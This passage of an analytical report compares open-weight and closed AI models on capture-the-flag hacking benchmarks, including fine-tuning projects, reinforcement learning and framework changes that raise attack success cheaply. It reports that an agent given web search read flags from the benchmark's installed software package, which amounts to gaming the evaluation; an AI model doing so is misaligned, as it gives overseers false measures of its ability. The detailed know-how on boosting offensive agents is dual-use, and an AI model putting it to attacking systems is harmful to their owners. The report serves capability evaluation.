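NYU CTF Bench accounts for 59% of the tasks and for 23 of the 28 tasks in Claude's lead over DeepSeek. On the other benchmarks combined, Claude solved 91 of 131 tasks and DeepSeek solved 86. If each benchmark counted equally, Claude would average 45.0% and DeepSeek 38.7%, which would reduce the gap from 8.7 percentage points to 6.3. DeepSeek, the open-weight model, could therefore look nearly level with Claude or far behind it, depending on the benchmark.

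The difference on NYU CTF Bench is too large to be chance. Even if the models had no solved challenges in common, the least favourable case for Claude, the split would be 35 to 12, and two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 0.1% of the time. The four-task difference on InterCode-CTF could easily be chance, as could Claude 3.5 Sonnet's four-task lead over Llama 3.1 405B on Cybench.

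InterCode-CTF was also too easy to separate strong models well. The benchmark study *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on tasks with Python solutions. The models reliably solved 19 of the 20 tasks from InterCode-CTF but only 2 of the 18 from Cybench. Cybench is harder, but its 40 tasks are too few for a one-task difference to mean much, so the true gap on Cybench could be as large as on NYU CTF Bench.

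Some of the gap on NYU CTF Bench may come from remembered solutions instead of skill, because many of the challenges have public write-ups. Lee and colleagues found that closed models' solve rate was more than twice as high on the benchmark as on new challenges in live contests, though this could be partly because the live contests were somewhat harder by one common rating. They also told D-CIPHER not to use any prior knowledge of the challenges, and the number solved with two models fell from 49 of 360 to 35. The instruction may also have discouraged the use of helpful general knowledge. The researchers did not test open-weight models, so it is unclear whether memory helped Claude more than DeepSeek.

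Agents can also look up answers. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER web search, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and they found 71 attempts to use published solutions. In one, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it. Zhuo and colleagues generated training examples with an EnIGMA-style prompt that allows the agent to use the internet. If their evaluation prompt did the same, models that were better at searching could have gained an advantage, though neither of their papers reports such a case.

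Zhuo and colleagues also ran models on a larger set, the 658 challenges they had collected for training, which range widely in difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.0% and DeepSeek-V3-0324 30.4%. Claude 3.7's lead over DeepSeek was about 6 percentage points, half its lead on NYU CTF Bench. The smaller open-weight models were much further behind, with Qwen3-32B solving 17.2% and Qwen3-14B 12.9%.

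The gap on these challenges also varied by skill. On forensics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek were almost level at 42% and 41%, while on web challenges Claude solved 62% and DeepSeek 33%. There were only 21 web challenges, so that difference is six challenges. Binary exploitation was hard for all the models, but the difference between large and small models was especially clear. Claude solved 14.7% of the 163 challenges and DeepSeek 12.0%, compared with 1.8% for both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

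### Models trained for software engineering

Zhuo and colleagues tested two models trained for software engineering, SWE-agent-LM-7B and SWE-agent-LM-32B, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Coder. They did worse than the Qwen2.5 models of the same size, even though EnIGMA shares much of its interface with a software engineering framework. Of the 323 tasks, the 7B version solved none, compared with 35 for Qwen2.5, and the 32B version solved 41, compared with 75.

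The 7B model's immediate problem was basic failures to follow instructions, which Zhuo and colleagues found when they read its runs. They took these failures as a sign that the model had overfitted to software engineering, meaning it had learned that kind of task too narrowly to adapt to another.

The 32B model could still follow basic instructions. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its lower score to the different demands of security work, which requires more exploration, searching for vulnerabilities, and specialised tools. A CTF player often has to find the fault without the description that an engineer repairing a program usually starts with.

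That explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. The 32B model fell short by 34 tasks, 31 of them in InterCode-CTF, where many solutions need only simple commands. On NYU CTF Bench it solved eight challenges and Qwen2.5 solved nine. Scores on the harder benchmarks could not have fallen much, but the loss on easy tasks suggests that the model had trouble adapting the way it worked, as well as with advanced security techniques.

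Later training also suggests that the 7B model had not lost its underlying knowledge. After Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned it on simulated hacking runs, it scored 16.7%, almost the same as the 16.8% that Qwen2.5-7B scored after the same training.

### Stronger closed models in 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3-0324 came out about a month apart, in February and March 2025, so they are a fair pair for comparing closed and open models at that time. They are less suitable for a comparison as of August, when the Amazon papers appeared, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. *Cyber-Zero* names OpenAI's o3 as a frontier model, but o3 is not among the twelve.

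The open-weight selection was more up to date, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder both dated from July. The comparison therefore sets some of the newest open-weight models against closed models whose developers had already released better ones. In CAISI's Cybench tests, which used a different framework, GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek V3.1, a newer version of the best open-weight model in the Amazon tests. This suggests that the near tie on Cybench between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3-0324 understated the gap between the best open and closed models by that August.

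## Fine-tuning open-weight models on records of solved challenges

Nearly all the open-weight scores so far are zero-shot. In 2025, the Amazon researchers who built EnIGMA+ fine-tuned open-weight models on records of solved CTF challenges. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 22.0% to 33.4% on the same 323 tasks, passing DeepSeek-V3-0324, the much larger model that produced the records. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better hacking skill and how much from practice with the framework.

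### Cyber-Zero: an imitated terminal

To teach an agent by example, researchers need whole trajectories, with the reasoning, the commands and the output of each command. These are scarce for CTF challenges because organisers often take the servers down after a contest. Competitors' write-ups remain available, but they mostly describe the solution, without the full output or every failed attempt.

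Cyber-Zero fills in the missing parts by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, play both sides of a session. As the competitor, the model sees only what a contestant would see and gives one command at a time. As the terminal, it sees the write-up and the flag, and makes up plausible output for each command without running it. If the competitor keeps making mistakes, the terminal adds a short hint. Without these hints, the competitor found far fewer flags. The competitor is also prompted to make mistakes on purpose, so that the records include failures and recoveries.

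Zhuo and colleagues collected write-ups from CTFtime, a public website about CTF contests. They dropped short ones and those without a verifiable flag, and left out every contest that appears in the three test benchmarks. This gave them 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges. They generated three trajectories from each write-up and kept a trajectory only if it passed four checks:

- The competitor recovered the exact flag.
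- Each response contained a single command, in the layout that EnIGMA expects.
- The terminal's output had the right layout too.
- A language model judged that the trajectory agreed with the write-up.

They also removed trajectories longer than 32,768 tokens to save computing power. After filtering, 9,464 of at most 18,564 trajectories remained. None of these checks shows that a real terminal would have produced the same output.

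### CTF-Dojo: working challenges

CTF-Dojo avoids that problem by running real challenges. Zhuo and colleagues took 658 of them from the archive of pwn.college, a security-teaching project at Arizona State University, and used a language model to write the setup files for each container. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, then attempted the challenges in EnIGMA+.

The researchers used two methods to increase the number of solved challenges. For the 150 challenges with a matching write-up, they put a redacted version in the prompt as a hint and deleted the hint from the record afterwards. In a test with six models, such hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. They also varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts. Over four attempts, this raised the number of challenges that DeepSeek solved at least once from 156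 to 217, partly because a container that was set up wrongly the first time might work the next.

The two models succeeded 1,006 times, on 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two successes per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate. This left 486 trajectories, about a twentieth of the number in Cyber-Zero.

### Scores before and after training

Both projects used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make the recorded response at each turn more likely. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in EnIGMA+, converted from percentages.

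| Model | Training | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 (13.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | CTF-Dojo | 49 | 8 | 4 | 61 (18.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Cyber-Zero | 59 | 12 | 4 | 75 (23.2%) |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 55 | 5 | 5 | 65 (20.1%) |
| Qwen3-14B | CTF-Dojo | 65 | 11 | 7 | 83 (25.7%) |
| Qwen3-14B | Cyber-Zero | 67 | 19 | 8 | 94 (29.1%) |
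| Qwen3-32B | None | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 (22.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B | CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 (31.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 (33.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 (30.3%) |

The group has two sets of scores for the untrained Qwen3 models, and the table uses the one that corresponds to whole numbers of tasks. Qwen3-32B gains 11.4 points from Cyber-Zero with this set and 13.1 with the other. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* quotes the 13.1-point gain.

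Every model improved on every benchmark after Cyber-Zero training. Most of the additional solved tasks were in InterCode-CTF, but the proportional gains were largest on NYU CTF Bench, where the number of solved tasks roughly tripled for the 32B model and quadrupled for the 8B model. The 8B model with Cyber-Zero training solved about as many tasks as the 32B model without it.

Training also narrowed the gap to the closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over the best open-weight model fell from 28 tasks to 18, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with the Cyber-Zero 32B model. The paper describes the 32B model as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude solved 12 more tasks. The tasks the 32B model solved cost $0.59, compared with $22.16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

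The Cyber-Zero 32B model solved ten more tasks than its teacher, DeepSeek. The lead comes entirely from NYU CTF Bench, where it solved 26 challenges and DeepSeek solved 12. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time if they had no solved challenges in common, and less often if they had some. The models tied on InterCode-CTF, and DeepSeek was ahead on Cybench.

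The student could outperform its teacher, DeepSeek, partly because its training records were better than DeepSeek's unaided attempts. The simulated terminal used human write-ups and gave hints, and the filters removed the sessions in which DeepSeek failed. The student had also trained on thousands of sessions in EnIGMA's format before the test, and DeepSeek had not.

### How much data, and what kind

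More training data usually helped. After training on 10% of the Cyber-Zero challenges, the 14B model solved 53 InterCode-CTF tasks, two fewer than without fine-tuning. After training on all of them, it solved 67. Training on several trajectories per challenge also worked better than training on one. On NYU CTF Bench, the 14B model solved 11 challenges after training on one trajectory per training challenge and 19 with three.

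In CTF-Dojo, the 14B model again gained nothing from a small training set, solving 64 of the 323 tasks after 100 trajectories and 65 before. Losing one or two tasks is no evidence of harm, but a little training evidently can't be relied on to help. The 32B model, by contrast, improved roughly in proportion to the number of trajectories. (Wei and colleagues trained a model on far fewer, 33 of its own successes.)

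Trajectories from real challenges seem to be better training data than simulated ones. The 14B model solved 65 InterCode-CTF tasks after training on CTF-Dojo and 53 after training on trajectories from 10% of the Cyber-Zero challenges, although the Cyber-Zero subset had about twice as many trajectories (roughly 950). Real execution may not be the only reason, because the two sets also cover different challenges and CTF-Dojo had a second teacher model.

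Adding a second teacher model probably made only a small difference. The 32B model scored 29.4% after training on Qwen3-Coder's successful trajectories alone, 31.3% on DeepSeek's and 31.9% on both, a gain of only two tasks over DeepSeek's set. Zhuo and colleagues credit the variety of the combined set, but that set presumably also had more trajectories.

Some training data made the model worse. In one experiment with Cyber-Zero, a single model wrote each session in one pass, including both the commands and their output, instead of two models taking turns. The sessions imitated EnIGMA's interface, but they were short and contained few errors. After training on them, the 8B model solved 23 InterCode-CTF tasks, down from 38, and none on the other two benchmarks. It also got stuck in loops in 74% of its InterCode-CTF runs, up from 36%. Training on the two-model sessions instead lowered that share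 from 36% to 11%. A likely explanation is that a model trained on solutions with few errors doesn't learn what to do when a command fails.

### Practice with the framework, or skill at hacking?

All the training trajectories followed EnIGMA's format, and the tests ran in EnIGMA+, which has the same commands. The training could therefore have taught a model to format its responses and use the framework's debugger and connection commands, as well as to solve challenges. The closed models had no such practice, so comparing them with the trained models is somewhat unfair.

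SWE-agent-LM-7B, a software-engineering model, shows how large the effect of format can be. It solved none of the InterCode-CTF tasks before Cyber-Zero training and 42 (46.2%) after it. Its parent, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 31 without any security training, so most of the gain was probably recovered ability, and only about 11 tasks were an improvement on the parent. The same training helped the parent solve 12 more tasks.

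Qwen3-32B, by contrast, already solved 60 of the 91 InterCode-CTF tasks before fine-tuning, so it must have been able to use the format reasonably well. Two of the experiments above also suggest that learning the format was not the main cause of its gains. Training on the single-pass sessions, which also used EnIGMA's format, made the models worse. And the 14B model gained nothing on InterCode-CTF from about 950 trajectories, though a format should be quick to learn.

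Neither result is conclusive. The damage from the single-pass sessions may have hidden a benefit from their format. The debugger commands may take longer to learn than the basic layout, and they may matter mainly on harder tasks.

Part of the improvement came from repeating actions less often, which is separate from learning the format or gaining security knowledge. Averaged over the benchmarks, Cyber-Zero training cut the share of runs with repeated actions from 46% to 19% for the 8B model and from 17% to 7% for the 32B model. This could explain much of the 8B model's gain on easy tasks. It can't explain most of the 32B model's gain on InterCode-CTF, where the share of runs with repeated actions fell by 5.6 percentage points and the success rate rose by 16.5.

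An experiment with a control group could separate these effects, but neither paper reports one. Researchers would train one copy of a model on security trajectories and another on the same number of EnIGMA trajectories about ordinary computing tasks, matched for length and share of mistakes. They would then test both copies and the untrained model in EnIGMA+ and in a framework with different commands, such as Cybench's. The control copy's gain over the untrained model in EnIGMA+ would show how much learning the format and general working habits helps. Any further gain by the security-trained copy would measure security skill, and if that skill is real, much of it should carry over to the unfamiliar framework.

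### Reinforcement learning

Other researchers have trained models by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. Both projects below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

*unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating format from skill. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to find flags hidden with a single feature of the operating system, such as a file's metadata. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning alone and first gave the other a "format pass", a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 492 successful trajectories from Claude Haiku 4.5. They then tested both copies on InterCode-CTF and on hiding techniques held out of the reinforcement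 learning.

| Qwen3-8B | New hiding techniques (of 225) | InterCode-CTF (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26 (11.6%) | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 62 (27.6%) | 32 |
| Format pass, then reinforcement learning | 98 (43.6%) | 23 |

The format pass helped greatly on tasks like those in training but not on the outside benchmark, which suggests that gains in the training framework can greatly overstate gains elsewhere. But Bradway and colleagues didn't score a model with only the format pass, so its separate effect is unknown, and Claude's trajectories may have taught more than format. They also trained each version only once. Even the rise from 23 to 32 on InterCode-CTF is uncertain, because the trained model solved 17 new tasks but no longer solved 8 old ones, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

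The framework affected results on InterCode-CTF more than the reinforcement learning did. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved 23 of 100 tasks in this framework, with 20 turns per task, but had solved 38 of 91 in EnIGMA+, with 40 turns.

Bradway and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because it could already write valid tool requests in their framework. In early trials, the framework mishandled requests from Llama 3.1 8B, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron 3 Super. Similar problems probably contributed to Llama 3's score of zero on NYU CTF Bench in 2024, and they were evidently still common in 2026.

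The other project, *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for penetration testing in two stages. In the first, the model read part of an expert's walkthrough of a practice machine and earned a reward for predicting the next command. In the second, it attempted InterCode-CTF tasks and earned rewards for valid commands and for flags. In the table, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

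| Training | AutoPenBench (of 33) | Cybench (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs only | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on InterCode-CTF only | 3 | 4 |
| Both stages of reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |

The rise from one solved task to eight on AutoPenBench is probably real, but the rise from three to six on Cybench could be chance. Layout accounts for a third of the maximum reward in the first stage, so this training also teaches both format and skill. But supervised fine-tuning on the same walkthroughs should have taught the layout too, and the resulting model solved no additional tasks, which is surprising given Cyber-Zero's success. Perhaps the walkthroughs, like the single-pass sessions, contained too few mistakes to learn from.

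Kong and colleagues say that their model, Pentest-R1, matches the best closed models on Cybench, where it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 15%. However, Claude had only 15 turns per attempt in their framework, and it scored 30% in EnIGMA+ with a single attempt of 40 turns. The Cybench figures for GPT-4o and several other models are the same as those Zhang and colleagues obtained with one attempt. Pentest-R1 had three attempts, which gives it an advantage in a comparison with those models.

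The second stage used InterCode-CTF for training, so that benchmark can no longer fairly test the resulting model. The *Survey* calls for standard rules on keeping training and evaluation tasks apart. To keep them separate, Zhuo and colleagues excluded the benchmarks' contests from Cyber-Zero and removed three overlapping challenges from CTF-Dojo.

### Newer base models

In *CT0* (2026), security training also improved the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B, raising its share of correct answers to Cybench's subtask questions from 7.6% to 21.1%. These figures are not comparable with scores for whole challenges.

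Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, fine-tuned three Qwen models on 164,269 trajectories. One of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 21.3% to 28.2% on NYU CTF Bench. On CyberGym, a benchmark of vulnerabilities in real software, the three models gained an average of 23.8 points, and the best reached 63.2%, tenth on the public leaderboard on 1 September 2026. The team has seven members, so small groups can do this kind of training. Such training can also lower scores. Li and colleagues report NYU CTF Bench results for two other models trained from a shared base that scored 19.7%. One scored 23.4% and the other 4.8%.

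Even before fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored higher on NYU CTF Bench than Qwen3-32B did after Cyber-Zero training (13.5%), and higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in EnIGMA+ (18.2%). The test conditions may have differed, so the exact differences mean little. But general progress between two generations of open-weight models of similar size seems to have raised scores at least as much as specialised training on 9,464 trajectories.

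## Changing the framework around one open-weight model

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, kept one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, mostly fixed and changed the framework around it. They measured how its score on InterCode-CTF changed when they allowed more attempts or turns, revised the prompt after each failure, or redesigned the agent's workflow. They also tried a small amount of self-training. They report a relative gain of more than 40% for under $36 of computing. Most of that gain came from letting the agent try again, which an attacker on a live system often can't do.

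### The base agent

The experiment used the NYU framework with a limit of 20 turns. Llama 3 and Mixtral had solved nothing in that framework in 2024. Wei and colleagues dropped ten of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks because of dead servers, images or a missing file. They ran the base agent ten times on the other 90 to see how hard each task was, then split them into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. They trained the model and chose between workflows using only the development tasks, so the test scores show whether an improvement carries over to new tasks.

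With one attempt per task, the base agent solved an average of about 21 of the 36 test tasks (0.58) over 12 runs. It averaged 19.8 in another set of runs, which the researchers used to classify failures. A difference of about one task between versions of the agent therefore means little.

The same agent averaged 6.5 solved challenges out of 200 on NYU CTF Bench and 2.6 out of 40 on Cybench. Qwen could evidently use the interface that had probably caused Llama 3 and Mixtral to fail, but not reliably. On NYU CTF Bench, about a fifth of its failures still ended in output that the framework could not parse.

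Wei and colleagues gave the agent no outside help, such as a stronger model, published solutions or hints from a person. It could learn only from its own records and from whether a flag was correct. A real attacker would have no reason to accept these limits, so the gains are closer to the minimum an attacker could achieve than to the maximum.

### Five changes and what they cost

The table gives the average number of test tasks solved after each change. Compute use is in GPU-hours (one H100 graphics processor running for one hour) and includes running the agent on the test tasks.

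| Change | Tasks solved (of 36) | Attempts counted | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 30 turns instead of 20 | 20.9 | 1 | not reported (2.5 for 40 turns) |
| Self-training on 33 successes | 19.2 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Workflow redesigned twice | 22.8 | 1 | about 5.5 |
| Repeated attempts | 29.0 | 10 | about 4 |
| Repeated attempts with revised prompts | 29.3 | 10 | not reported (8 for 15 attempts) |

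The GPU time for ten repeated attempts is an estimate. It assumes the agent retries only the tasks it has not yet solved, so later attempts take less time. That assumption roughly reproduces the researchers' own figure of 8 GPU-hours for 33 attempts.

Raising the turn limit from 10 to 20 and then 30 increased the average number of solved tasks from 17.3 to 19.8 and then 20.9. Scores stopped improving at 40 turns. In one run with a limit of 60, the agent began repeating itself at turn 5 and continued until the limit. On the harder benchmarks, extra turns mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. When the limit on NYU CTF Bench rose from 10 to 30, turn-limit failures fell from 131 to 73, but failures from badly formatted output rose from 14 to 61. The agent solved fewer than two additional challenges.

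**Self-training.** The base agent solved 33 development tasks in a single run, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on the records of those successes. They report that the model trained for five epochs (five passes through the data) did consistently better than the original on the test tasks. But their failure counts rose from 16.2 before training to 16.8 after, so any gain was probably small.

After ten epochs of training, the model did better on the development tasks with one attempt but worse with many, because its attempts had become more alike. On the test tasks, it got stuck repeating itself twice as often as the base model. More varied training data may avoid this problem. When Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 9,464 trajectories, it outperformed the original model at every number of attempts from one to five.

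**Workflow redesign.** Qwen redesigned its own framework. It received the framework's code, the earlier designs and their scores on the development tasks, and rewrote the function that controls each turn. The new function could, for example, ask the model for several responses and choose one. The agent solved 22.8 test tasks after two rounds of redesign and 22.6 after nine, so the extra rounds brought no benefit. Nine rounds took about 20 GPU-hours, well over the budget of eight.

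The failure counts suggest why the redesign helped:

| Reason for failure | Base agent | 30 turns | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of turns | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Filled the context window | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Badly formatted output | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Kept repeating one response | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Submitted wrong flags | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All failures (of 36 tasks) | 16.2 | 15.1 | 13.2 |

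Formatting failures disappeared, as most should when the code around the model handles its responses better. More runs instead ended because the agent ran out of turns. The new workflow also used about a fifth more compute per task, so some of the gain may come from extra work within each turn.

The gain of three tasks out of 36 is far smaller than the one Turtayev and colleagues achieved for GPT-4o, which solved 45 more of 85 tasks in their new framework. This is probably because their original framework cut off most of each command's output and dropped old turns, while the NYU framework already had a fuller memory and specialised tools.

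**Prompt revision.** After each failed attempt, Qwen read the record and listed one thing to stop doing and up to three to try. The framework added these notes to the task description for the next attempt.

It is hard to tell how much the notes helped. In one example, the notes included advice to try common cryptographic phrases as keys. But the agent succeeded after correcting the capitalisation of a flag it had already decrypted, so the extra attempt may have mattered more than the advice.

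### What the 40% gain measures

The gain is relative to the base score. A 40% increase on 0.58 gives 0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81, so the agent went from about 21 solved tasks to at least 29. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a plain-language account of the study, writes that the success rate improved "by over 40%". Readers could easily mistake this for 40 percentage points, which would put the score at 0.98.

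The comparison also mixes two kinds of score. The 0.58 is pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt, while the 0.81 allows several attempts. Giving the unchanged base agent ten attempts raises its score to 29.0/36 ≈ 0.81, a relative gain of 39%, so repetition alone accounts for nearly all of the headline figure.

Measuring what the framework added requires comparing runs with the same number of attempts. With one attempt, the redesigned workflow solved 22.8 tasks, compared with 19.8 for the original. Prompt revision had its largest advantage over plain repetition at five attempts, when it solved 28.0 tasks compared with 27.1. With ten attempts, prompt revision solved 29.3 and plain repetition solved 29.0.

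Wei and colleagues nevertheless rank prompt revision as the most dangerous of the five changes, because it searches more efficiently. Their cost figures make this less certain. Eight GPU-hours pay for 33 plain attempts but only 15 with revised prompts. The researchers note that the benefit of repetition often follows a curve of the form

pass@k ≈ exp(a · k^(−b))

Here a is negative and b is positive, so the score rises towards 1 more and more slowly. Fitting this curve to the base agent's scores for one and ten attempts gives a ≈ −0.54 and b ≈ 0.40. The fitted curve predicts 0.75 for five attempts, which matches the agent's actual score, and about 0.87 for 33. If the curve holds that far, repetition alone could match or beat prompt revision for the same money. It may not hold, because there may be tasks the model can't solve however often it tries.

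The $36 is the approximate price of renting the processors for eight hours. It excludes the researchers' work on the prompts and software, though anyone can now download their code. Even if the true cost were several times higher, a criminal group could easily afford it. For this reason, Wei and colleagues recommend that safety evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and turns until scores level off, and show that the scores have done so. Many published evaluations instead stop at an arbitrary number.

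### Systems that can be reset and systems that cannot

Repeated attempts work well on CTF tasks because the flag confirms a successful attempt and a fresh container removes all traces of a failed one. Some real attacks share both features. For example, an attacker who has copied a program or a file of hashed passwords can work on it privately for as long as they can pay for it.

An attacker usually can't reset a live system, and lockouts and blocked addresses can make the second attempt harder than the first. Wei and colleagues count only one attempt for such systems, which excludes both repeating the attempt and revising the prompt.

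Allowing only one attempt removes about two-thirds of the gain. From a base of 19.8 solved tasks, prompt revision over ten attempts added 9.5 (48%), while workflow redesign, the best change that needs only one attempt, added 3.0 (15%). Even the 15% may not carry over fully to live systems, because it comes from practice tasks with no defender. Extra turns are also less useful where a mistaken command can't be undone.

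Limiting the agent to one attempt is most realistic for a single, well-monitored target. It is too strict for an attacker who finds many systems with the same weakness and doesn't care which one they compromise, because they can move on to the next after a failure. Wei and colleagues treat such a supply of identical targets as equivalent to a reset. An attacker can also study a target from outside, build a copy and rehearse on it, and Wei and colleagues assume something like this when they give the agent development tasks.

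Self-training is the only one of the five changes that alters the model's weights. Users of a closed model could make the other four, and some closed-model developers sell fine-tuning as a service. But a closed model's developer may notice the many failed attempts and step in. The experiment did not include a closed model, so it can't show whether open-weight models gain more from these changes.

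### The same model in EnIGMA+

What is probably the same Qwen model scored 68.1% on InterCode-CTF in EnIGMA+, or 62 of 91 tasks. Subtracting the 58% from the NYU framework suggests that EnIGMA+ adds ten percentage points, but several other things differ:

| | NYU framework | EnIGMA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 36 test tasks | 91 |
| Turns | 20 | 40 |
| Choice of each word | Partly random | Always the most likely |
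| Runs behind the score | 12 | 1 |
| Interactive debugger and server tools | No | Yes |

The base agent solved 33 of the 54 development tasks and an average of about 21 test tasks, for a total of about 54 of 90, or 60%. This narrows the gap to about eight points on nearly the whole benchmark. A higher turn limit would probably narrow it further, since going from 20 to 30 turns added about three points on the test tasks. The remaining gap of roughly five points may reflect the tools, the prompts, the different random settings and the luck of a single run, but their effects can't be separated.

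Qwen also scored slightly higher in EnIGMA+ on the harder benchmarks. It solved nine of 192 challenges on NYU CTF Bench and four of 40 on Cybench, compared with averages of 6.5 of 200 and 2.6 of 40 in the NYU framework. The consistently higher scores suggest that EnIGMA+ suits the model somewhat better, if only because it allows more turns. To measure the effect of the framework, researchers would have to run the model in both frameworks on the same tasks, with the same turn limit and several runs in each.

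### HackSynth and D-CIPHER

Other studies show that framework settings can affect open-weight models differently from closed ones. In *HackSynth*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2024) used a simple framework in which a planner writes one command at a time and a summariser updates a running account of what has happened. The planner sees only that account, not the full history. They tested six open-weight models and two closed ones for 20 steps on 120 picoCTF challenges and 80 from OverTheWire, a site that teaches security through linked exercises.

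| Model | picoCTF (of 120) | OverTheWire (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 41 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 29 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27 | 23 |
| Qwen2-72B | 25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18 | 14 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 14 | 11 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 7 |

The step limit affected the ranking. On picoCTF, Llama 3.1 70B was ahead of GPT-4o for the first three steps, but GPT-4o later overtook it. The two Phi models gained little from additional steps because they kept returning to the same failed approach.

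Muzsai and colleagues also varied how much of each command's output reached the summariser. On picoCTF, scores rose as the limit increased to 250 characters and then fell, apparently because longer output buried the useful part. Turtayev and colleagues, by contrast, had raised their limit for GPT-4o from 500 characters to 3,500. Muzsai and colleagues chose the HackSynth limit by testing two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini, and then applied it to all eight models. That limit may be too low for stronger models, so the table may understate GPT-4o's lead.

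Refusals may also have lowered GPT-4o's score. About 15% of its planner responses contained no command, which Muzsai and colleagues attribute to ethical objections. Phi-3-mini failed to produce a command in 27% of its responses, usually because it left out the required markers. The scores don't distinguish between these problems, but a better parser would help only with missing markers.

Muzsai and colleagues report that choosing words partly at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, raised performance by 38%. They also report that performance was stable as they raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a temperature of 0 should amount to always taking the most likely word. At a temperature of 2, the agent's commands damaged its own container so badly that it could not finish 100 challenges.

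D-CIPHER, the framework that divides work between a planner and executors, shows how a more elaborate design can fail with an open-weight model. Udeshi and colleagues compared three closed models in three frameworks on NYU CTF Bench, taking the EnIGMA scores from the earlier paper on that framework, but they tested Llama 3.1 405B only in D-CIPHER. Converted from percentages, the numbers of challenges solved out of 200 are:

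| Model | NYU framework | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 27 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 19 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | not tested | not tested | 6 |

The strongest model solved 12 more challenges after the move to D-CIPHER, while GPT-4 Turbo solved one more. If weaker open-weight models also benefit less, a sophisticated framework could widen the gap between them and the best closed models. Lee and colleagues later found that EnIGMA outperformed D-CIPHER, so the ranking of the frameworks is uncertain.

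Llama scored low because D-CIPHER relies on the model's native function calling, and Llama often got the syntax wrong. The framework treated those calls as ordinary text and ran nothing. Llama also called functions that did not exist. When Udeshi and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 405B as planner but used the smaller Llama 3.3 70B to carry out the tasks, the pair solved no challenges.

Udeshi and colleagues' conclusion that Llama 3.1 405B can't operate as an agent is too strong. The same model solved three Cybench tasks when it only had to write a line beginning "Command:", and it solved ten AutoPenBench tasks over five tries in VulnBot. Dividing the labour adds places where a badly formatted request can stop the work, and Llama was especially prone to that error.

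### Finding bugs instead of flags

In 2026, researchers began to test open-weight models on finding flaws in software. A CTF challenge contains a planted flaw, and the flag confirms that the solver has exploited it. In bug-finding, the code may contain no flaw at all, so the framework also has to show that a suspected one is real, for instance with an input that crashes the program. False alarms waste the time of whoever has to check them.

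Bug-finding is in one respect easier than breaking into a live network, because the agent can usually work on a private copy of the software and start again after every failure. The gains from repetition that Wei and colleagues measured are therefore more relevant to bug-finding, provided that the framework can reliably recognise success.

In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared five open-weight models with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 on finding a famous flaw in crackaddr, a function of the mail program Sendmail. The models were tested on four versions of the code: the original source, a rewritten version, a compiled program, and a deliberately scrambled compiled program. The flaw fits in a small piece of code, so finding it doesn't require a long memory, but it does require reasoning through a complicated sequence of states.

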